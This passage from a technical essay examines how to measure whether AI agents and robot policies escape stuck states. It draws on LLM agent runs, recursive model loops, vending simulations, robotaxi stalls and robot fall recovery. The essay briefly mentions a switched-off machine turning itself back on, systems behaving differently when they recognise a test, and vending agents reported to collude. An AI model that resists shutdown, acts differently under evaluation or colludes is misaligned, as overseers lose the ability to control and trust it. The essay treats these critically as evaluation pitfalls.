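The 69.5% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Agents solved the task 72% of the time in software engineering but only 19% of the time in computer use, which made up nearly three-quarters of the runs. If these rates apply to runs with a mistake, about 55% of those runs would never have recovered under an even mix of the two. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A programming agent can detect a mistake from a failing test and confirm the fix with a passing one, while computer-use tasks give less feedback of either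 kind. The escape ratio therefore depends on both the agent and its environment, as in any closed loop.

The figure is also not an escape ratio from a restart test, because each run continued only once from its first mistake and the runs had different lengths. It excludes the approximately 43% of failed runs in which the annotators found no single turning point.

The same labels show why a tester should count lasting recoveries. In software engineering and computer use, 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that was correct in itself but followed an error the agent had never undone. Streaks of wrong steps were usually short, but the end of a streak doesn't mean the agent has fixed its error. After a wrong step, the next step was also wrong 40.4% of the time in software engineering and 58.1% in computer use, compared with 3.0% and 5.3% after a correct step. If those chances stay constant, a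 streak of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use.

### Moved for a moment or for good

Kaplanski measured the difference directly in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026). The experiments fed a language model's output back to it as input for 30 steps, inserted text partway through, and checked whether the output moved to a different cluster of similar texts. Most used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model.

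When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, inserting about 40 tokens of well-chosen text was enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. That figure overstates the text's effect, because random sampling alone made two undisturbed twins end in different clusters 35% of the time. Even 400 inserted tokens raised this rate by only about 32 percentage points.

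Kaplanski counts an escape as lasting if the text immediately moves the run to another cluster and the run is outside its original cluster at the last step. With 400 tokens, 36% of runs met this condition. Only 16% were still in the cluster they had first moved to. Both measures use only the run's cluster right after the text and at the last step, so a run that returned to its original cluster and left again would still count as a lasting escape.

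When the loop kept its whole history instead, lasting escape reached 50% at about 400 tokens and 75–80% at 1,500. With the shorter memory, the inserted text had dropped out after 10 to 15 steps and lost most of its influence. Two agents with the same model but different rules for what to remember can therefore have different traps, so testers need to report the memory rule along with the escape ratio.

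In another type of loop, each output replaces all the earlier text. When the inserted text replaced the model's output, nearly every run switched cluster, because the inserted text was then the entire state. When the model could read the inserted text but still wrote its own output, only 12% to 32% of runs switched. A tester who edits an agent's saved conversation before restarting it faces the same problem, since the edit, rather than the policy, may cause a recovery.

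None of these clusters is right or wrong, so leaving one isn't necessarily an improvement. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Ko and Geiping study conversations where no task defines success. They had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Conversations started in a similar region and drifted towards regions typical of each model. For a few models, they repeated the debates with new random seeds, and the repeated debates ended in similar places.

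They also report a separation score above 1 for every model, but this proves nothing. The score divides the mean squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points. If W_A and W_B are the two spreads and d is the distance between the two centres, it equals

(W_A + W_B + d²) / W_A,

which is above 1 whenever the end points vary at all. Two models with identical sets of end points would score 2, and four of the eight models in the table scored less than that. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence.

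Ko and Geiping measured end points at the last turn, so the data don't show that conversations would stay there. When they paired different models, the models shifted each other away from their usual regions, some much more than others. Even if these regions are attractors, calling one a trap requires a reason to want the conversation to end up elsewhere. A debate that turns into mutual thanks might be a trap for a user who wanted arguments but a good ending for one who wanted agreement.

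### Loops written into the program

An agent's harness can keep it stuck in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such cases. One example is an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again. The number of attempts is unlimited, so a model that keeps returning empty answers will run up costs indefinitely.

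One analysis tool reads a project's code without running it. It looks for cycles that repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the stored text, and then checks whether a limit on attempts, time or cost covers the whole cycle. The limit has to cover the whole cycle because, for example, a cap on an inner agent's turns won't stop an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent.

The tool reported 74 problems in 6,549 projects, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, or 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher because the tool can miss cases. Reviewers counted a problem as confirmed if they found no effective limit in the code, whether or not they saw the program loop forever.

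Legitimate repetition was again a major source of false alarms. The tool filters out common patterns such as paging through search results, but 272 of the 340 remaining cycles were harmless. A language model then removed all but 6 of the harmless ones.

Hou and colleagues leave out loops in which the agent merely makes no progress, since these can't be found by reading the code. The two kinds of loop also need different remedies. Adding a limit to the harness stops the costs, but it turns an endless run into a censored one and doesn't make the model better at the task. To find out whether the harness or the model is responsible, a tester can restart from the same checkpoint with the same model and a corrected harness, and then with the original harness and a different model.

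### A simulated year of business

Running a vending machine has become a popular test of how well agents perform over long periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents ran a simulated vending business, and every model had trouble staying coherent. Typically, a failing agent misunderstood something, such as believing that an order had already arrived, and then fell into loops unrelated to the business or gave up. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, had runs that failed badly. The models generally stagnated well after their memory had filled up, so full memory wasn't the direct cause.

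These runs are natural candidates for a restart test, but the published description covers how runs go wrong, not how many recover when restarted from a saved point of failure. Recovery is even harder to see in the current version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it lasts a simulated year, adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, and scores a model by its final balance, averaged over five runs. The developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

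Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three recent models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average balance of $11,182. Competition probably reduces each machine's profit, so this balance can't be compared directly with the human estimate. It also doesn't show whether any run got stuck.

*AhaBench* (2026) includes a similar task, which shows that final profit can differ greatly from profit over the whole period. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro finished with an average profit of $495, but its profit averaged over the whole period was −$10. It repeatedly tried to stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three of its five runs, it eventually found a workable approach and recovered, and in the other two it went bankrupt. Recovery is therefore possible in tasks of this kind, but the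 95% interval for the recovery rate is about 15% to 95%.

### Cars that stop and arms that stall

A robot's environment is physical, so a tester can restore it exactly only in simulation. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example of a trap, in which some simulated self-driving cars stopped and then failed to start again. Their policies had learned to drive in the simulator CARLA by imitating recorded trips.

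The problem comes from the recordings. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the recording has ten frames per second, staying put is the right action in 299 of the 300 frames. A policy that never moves off is therefore right 99.7% of the time. It can learn not to accelerate when its speed is zero, which then keeps it stopped. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. To reduce it, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which encouraged it to rely on the scene rather than the speed reading.

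CARLA's public leaderboard ends a run and records the car as blocked if it takes no action for 180 simulated seconds. This rule detects stalls and sets a time horizon, but it doesn't identify the cause. A car with the inertia problem gets the same label as one waiting behind an obstacle that it can't legally pass.

A tester can distinguish these cases by saving the simulator's state when the car is blocked and restarting from three copies. The tester leaves the first copy unchanged, removes the obstacle from the second, and gives the policy a false speed reading of a few metres per second in the third. If the car moves only in the second copy, the obstacle was holding it. If it moves only in the third, the inertia problem is the likely cause.

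Robot arms can stall too, like the idling policies mentioned at the start. Many newer robots use vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simplest stall detector checks whether the joints have moved less than a set distance over the last few seconds, but it will also flag an arm that is carefully lining up a plug with a socket.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 robot-arm runs stall, and the detector catches 45 of them but also flags 10% of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are real. If the system responds to each alarm with a random movement to free the arm, it will disturb about two healthy runs for every stalled one it helps. In simulation, a tester can identify false alarms in advance by resuming the unchanged policy from each flagged state.

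On a real robot, the tester has to put the arm and objects back by hand, which unavoidably introduces small differences in position, so the restarts begin near the stalled state rather than exactly in it. If the arm escapes in eight of ten attempts, the original stall may have depended on an exact position that none of the attempts reproduced.

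## When an escape rate is evidence about safety

Suppose one policy leaves a region after 50 steps on average and another takes 10,000. To conclude that the first policy is safer, we need to know that the two policies enter the region about equally often and do similar harm there, that leaving leads somewhere better, that staying is bad, and that the test resembles ordinary use. We also need to know whether anyone has trained either policy to do well on the test.

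### How often the policy gets in

Let a be the probability per step that a policy outside the trap enters it, and m the mean number of steps it then stays. Over a long run without resets, the policy alternates between an average of 1/a steps outside and m steps inside. The share of time it spends stuck is therefore

m / (1/a + m) = am / (1 + am).

| | Entry rate (a) | Mean stay (m) | Share of time stuck |
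|---|---|---|---|
| Trap A | 0.00001 | 10,000 steps | 9% |
| Trap B | 0.01 | 50 steps | 33% |

The policy leaves trap B 200 times faster than trap A, yet B takes up nearly four times as much of the policy's time. The formula describes long-run behavior, and the contrast is greater in short episodes. Only about 1% of 1,000-step episodes that start outside enter trap A, and the policy spends about 0.5% of its time there across all such episodes.

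The harm also depends on what a visit costs. If each visit costs K and each step inside costs c, the average harm per step is

a(K + cm) / (1 + am).

When most of the harm comes at entry, leaving sooner can increase the average harm. Suppose a robot drops its load whenever it enters trap B, so that K = 100 and c = 0. The average harm is 0.67 per step if the robot leaves after 50 steps, but rises to 0.95 if it learns to leave after 5, because it can enter again sooner.

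A tester can estimate the entry rate a by counting entries in ordinary runs and dividing by the number of steps spent outside the trap. If the rate is constant, the tester needs about 300,000 steps without an entry to show with 95% confidence that a is no higher than in trap A.

A robot policy can recover better than another and still fail more often. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded actions in a simulator up to a point where a run had gone wrong, then handed control of the robot arm to a policy, which had to finish the original task. On one of their two platforms, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of trials from ordinary starts but only 48.00% from these difficult states. Another policy, π0.5, succeeded in 94.17% and 64.40%. Choosing by recovery rate would therefore favor π0.5, which failed about five times as often from ordinary starts.

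If the same recovery rates applied in ordinary episodes, π0.5 would have to get into trouble in about 16% of them and UnifoLM in about 2%. The true figures could be quite different, because only 42 of the 200 test situations came from the policies' own undisturbed runs. The rest came from random disturbances and from people who deliberately steered the robot into trouble.

### Where the exits lead

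A tester also has to count each exit separately and decide how bad it is, because some escapes end in a crash. In the two-state trap, a quarter of escapes did.

*DUGM-R* (2026) compares ways of steering a simulated robot among pedestrians. One planner timed out in 61.1% of runs and reached the goal in 35.6%, which leaves at most 3.3% for collisions. A learned policy with a recovery routine reached the goal in 76.7% of runs but collided in 13.3%. If the learned policy's other runs all timed out, the planner was the safer choice for anyone who considers a collision more than about five times as bad as a timeout. This trade-off isn't inevitable, since adding the recovery routine raised success and reduced collisions for all three kinds of learned policy in the comparison.

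Some attempts to escape leave the robot worse off. In *WayFinder* (2026), a language model suggests new waypoints to a robot that seems to have stalled. On the hardest of four maps for this measure, the largest model had a recovery rate of 52.38% and a "failed recovery" rate of 7.85%, which covers cases where the waypoints drew the robot off a workable path or caused a new failure. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) reports that a line-following vehicle found its line again in 86.6% of 119 cases, in a median of 3.26 seconds. In some of the remaining cases, errors in its estimated position left it further from the line than standing still would have.

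Some definitions of escape also include bad exits. *Blind-Wayfarer* (2025) tests navigation methods in a simulated forest and counts a robot as having escaped if it goes off the edge of the map. That is reasonable for comparing ways around obstacles, but a real rover that leaves its mapped area may be lost.

### When staying put is right

A policy should stay in many of the states it never leaves. In Nasir and Zenati's Pendulum test, all the runs ended with the pendulum balanced upright. If a tester restarted the policy there and counted any other state as an escape, the escape ratio would be 0, which is what the task requires. A walking policy should likewise stay in a steady gait. A machine that someone has switched off should also stay off, even though switching itself back on would give it a higher escape rate.

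Loops are no more suspicious in themselves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied policies that carry a memory from one step to the next. The agents solved the same maze or video-game level repeatedly, returning to the start after each success but keeping their memory. Once an agent had found a good route, its memory settled into a loop that repeated with every attempt. When the experimenters disturbed the agent's position or memory, it soon returned to the loop. Mathematicians call this a stable limit cycle, and it appeared with two training methods and three kinds of network.

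A recurrence detector would flag this as a trap with no exit, although the agent reaches the goal on every lap. The regular resets help create the loops, and Li, Wu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with such episodes. They also compared trained policies with random networks, not with trained policies that had got stuck. Their results therefore show that successful policies can have stable loops, but not that a stable loop indicates success, since an agent stuck in a bad loop might return to it just as reliably.

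Driverless cars usually respond to confusion by stopping, but stopping is only safe in some places. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and stayed there. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Crews had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted there after a malfunction. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, but no injuries were reported.

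Cars can also fail to stay stopped. Jacobs mentions in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had recalled software earlier that month because some of its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. If the target set were "moving past the obstacle", a restart test would count passing the bus as a quick escape.

Sometimes staying put is merely the best available option. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* describes about a dozen robotaxis stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in 2026, some until their batteries ran out. Nobody reported an injury, but one car caught fire after driving over fireworks. A policy that tried harder to get moving might have done more damage.

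The tester should therefore decide which states the policy ought to stay in before looking at any escape rates. In those states, leaving counts as a failure. A good test also changes the situation partway through. For example, the car should wait while the school bus is loading and drive on once it has left.

### From the test to ordinary use

Most restart tests take place in a simulator, because it can restore a state exactly. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) directly compares simulated and real recovery of a fallen humanoid robot, using policies trained in simulation and then tried on the real machine.

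| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up from its back | 95.3% | 78.3% |
| Rolling from its front onto its back | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Getting up, trained with a simplified body shape | 94.0% | 0 of 5 |

The first two policies faced six real surfaces, including snow and a grassy slope, so harder ground may explain some of the drop in the first row. It can't explain the last row, where the ground was flat. If that policy succeeded 94% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row would be less than one in a million. He, Dong and colleagues believe that the robot's contact with the ground differed from what the policy had learned to handle. The success rates of the two getting-up policies differed by little more than one percentage point in simulation, so the simulated figures were almost no use for predicting that one of them would fail.

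In other tests, fall recovery transferred better to real robots. *SoccerDiffusion* (2025) reports recovery from all 40 simulated falls and 38 of 40 real ones. In *HiFAR* (2025), a real humanoid got up in all 40 trials. But even a perfect score in 40 trials is compatible with a failure rate of about 7%.

In tests of ordinary tasks, the gap between real and simulated success rates varies with the robot. In *RESET* (2026), two robots with fixed arms succeeded almost as often in reality as in simulation (91% against 97%, and 95% against 96%), but a humanoid succeeded in only 33% of real trials against 84% in simulation. *RESET* also recreated each real trial in the simulator, object by object, and for the first fixed-arm robot the real and simulated outcomes matched in 95% of 80 trials. A simulator that predicted success every time would have matched in 91%, so the useful figure for a trap test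 is how often the simulator reproduces the real failures.

A tester also cannot assume that the simulator always errs in the same direction. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Among the paired trials with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real robot. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound. But in *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real trials and only 34% of simulated ones. A simulation may therefore contain traps that don't occur on the real robot, as well as lack traps that do.

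Conditions also change after a test. In *FR-Net* (2025), simulated four-legged robots recovered from more than 90% of falls on easy ground, but from 69.5% on the roughest ground and 64.1% on the most difficult beams. Because an average over a long period can hide the worst moments, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts safety violations in the first 1,000 steps after each change separately from those 3,000 to 5,000 steps later. A tester could measure escape the same way by restarting the policy just after a change in, say, friction or load.

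If the policy keeps learning, each update produces a new policy, and the old escape rates no longer apply. Repeating the restarts from the old candidates will show whether those traps are still there, but finding new traps takes a new search.

Memory is easier to overlook because it may not appear in the simulator's state. Li, Wu and colleagues changed only an agent's memory, giving it the memory it would have had after learning the maze, and it typically settled on the right route after about 50 steps instead of 250. *RoboRecover* restores the robot and the objects but starts each policy with a fresh history. This gives all policies the same starting point, but it could free a policy that was stuck because of its memory. It could also handicap one that needs its history to track how much of the task it has done.

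If a system can recognise a test and behaves differently in it, its escape rate measures only how it behaves when tested.

### Training to the test

An escape rate is less informative once developers train a policy to improve it. Suppose the developers of the twelve-cell grid policy know about the loop between C1 and C2. They train the policy to leave those two cells, and count any other cell as an escape. This policy would satisfy them:

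```
      1   2   3   4
A     →   →   →   G
B     ↓   ←   ↑   ↑
C     →   ↑   ←   ↑
```

The agent goes from C1 to C2 and then up to B2, so it escapes in two steps from C1 and in one from C2. The escape ratio has risen from 0 to 1. But from B2 the agent moves left to B1, then down to C1, and repeats the loop. The old trap caught three of the eleven possible starts and the new one catches five, so with a reward of 1 at the goal, the mean return has fallen from 0.73 to 0.55.

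Using the goal as the target set would expose this immediately. For tasks without a goal, the tester can search for candidates again after training and check whether the policy keeps returning to them. The line-following vehicle had a mild form of this problem. It needed a grace period after each recovery because it could otherwise switch repeatedly in and out of recovery mode.

Developers can inflate an escape ratio by choosing the best of several versions of a policy, even if they never train on the ratio. Suppose 20 versions all have a true escape ratio of 60%, and each gets 50 restarts. The best of the 20 will score about 73% on average through luck alone. Testing the chosen version on a fresh set of restarts removes this bias.

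Keeping some candidates out of training helps too. Li, Zhao and colleagues developed their recovery methods on 800 situations and tested them on 200 others. One method, which lets a separately trained policy take over for 30 steps and then returns control to π0.5, raised recovery on those 200 situations from 64.4% to 71.2%. The robot also had to finish the original task, so wandering off didn't count as recovery. This is good evidence that training for recovery can work, at least for new situations of the same kinds.

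### A warning sign or a pass mark?

A low escape rate is a good warning sign because the tester can identify a problem without having found every trap. If ordinary runs reach a state that the policy should leave, and runs restarted from that state stay there, there is a problem. The low rate also identifies a state to investigate, whereas a poor average return shows only that something went wrong somewhere.

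*RoboRecover* shows how much ordinary tests can miss. On the platform where UnifoLM did so well, all six policies succeeded in at least 85% of trials from ordinary starts, but none recovered in more than 64.4% of trials from the difficult states. On the other platform, policies recovered in only 15% to 20% of trials from states where they themselves had failed. The best alternative policy succeeded in 58% to 70% of trials from the same states, so most of those states must have been recoverable and the policies that failed had a fault to fix.

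The size of that last gap is partly due to the researchers choosing states from which the original policy had gone on to fail, which puts that policy at a disadvantage. The two top-ranked policies on that platform were the only two that had supplied none of the states. The low rates are still a useful warning about each policy, but they are a poor basis for ranking the policies.

A high escape rate is much weaker evidence and should not serve as a pass mark for safety. It covers only the candidates the search found, so a policy passes automatically if the search finds none, as happened with Nasir and Zenati's MountainCar policy.

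A high escape rate on known traps can matter little if the search missed another trap. Suppose one episode in 1,000 enters a known trap, and the policy escapes 99% of the time. That leaves one stuck episode in 100,000. If a missed trap also catches one episode in 1,000 and has no exit, it causes 100 times as many stuck episodes. Raising the escape rate for the known trap from 99% to 99.9% would then reduce the total number of stuck episodes by less than 1%.

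Many accidents, such as a car hitting a cyclist at full speed, don't involve getting stuck, so there is no escape time to measure. A pass mark would also give developers a reason to train for the test and to make policies leave places where they ought to stay. For example, if a regulator had required stopped robotaxis to get moving within a minute, a car could have complied by passing a stopped school bus.

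### What to report with an escape figure

An escape figure is hard to interpret unless the report also states the following:

- The candidates, including how the tester found them and how the restarts sampled their starting states. Li, Zhao and colleagues kept only situations from which four reference policies succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 trials. A different cut-off would have changed every recovery rate.
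- The target set. In *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026), a simulated robot was 1.2 metres off its route and had to rejoin it. It completed the route in 57.1% of runs if its centre had to come within 0.20 metres of each goal, and in 75.7% if its body only had to touch a slightly larger disk. Without the displacement, the figures were 54.0% and 77.4%, so most of the failures probably had little to do with recovery. A comparison with undisturbed runs is worth reporting whenever the target is to finish a task.
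- The horizon, and how long the policy has to stay out. *ROOF* (2026) gives both for a humanoid that gets up under an obstacle. The robot has to stand within 20 seconds and remain standing for another 3.
- The noise in the policy's actions, its observations and the environment.
- The number of runs, the number of different starting states and a confidence interval. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), the new method succeeded in 15 of 30 trials on real robots and its rivals in 12 and 11. The paper rightly says that this doesn't establish that the method is better.
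- The exits, with a separate count for each, and the number of runs still inside at the horizon.
- The entry rate in ordinary use, or at least the number of entries and the number of steps observed.

A complete report can be short. For example, a tester might report that they restarted a policy once from each of 200 saved simulator states, recorded where ordinary episodes first entered the region. The policy kept its normal action noise, and the horizon was 1,000 steps. Of the 200 runs, 90 reached the goal and stayed there, 30 crashed and 80 were still inside the region at the end. The escape ratio for the goal is 45%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 52%. In ordinary episodes, the policy entered the region 200 times in 20 million steps spent outside it.
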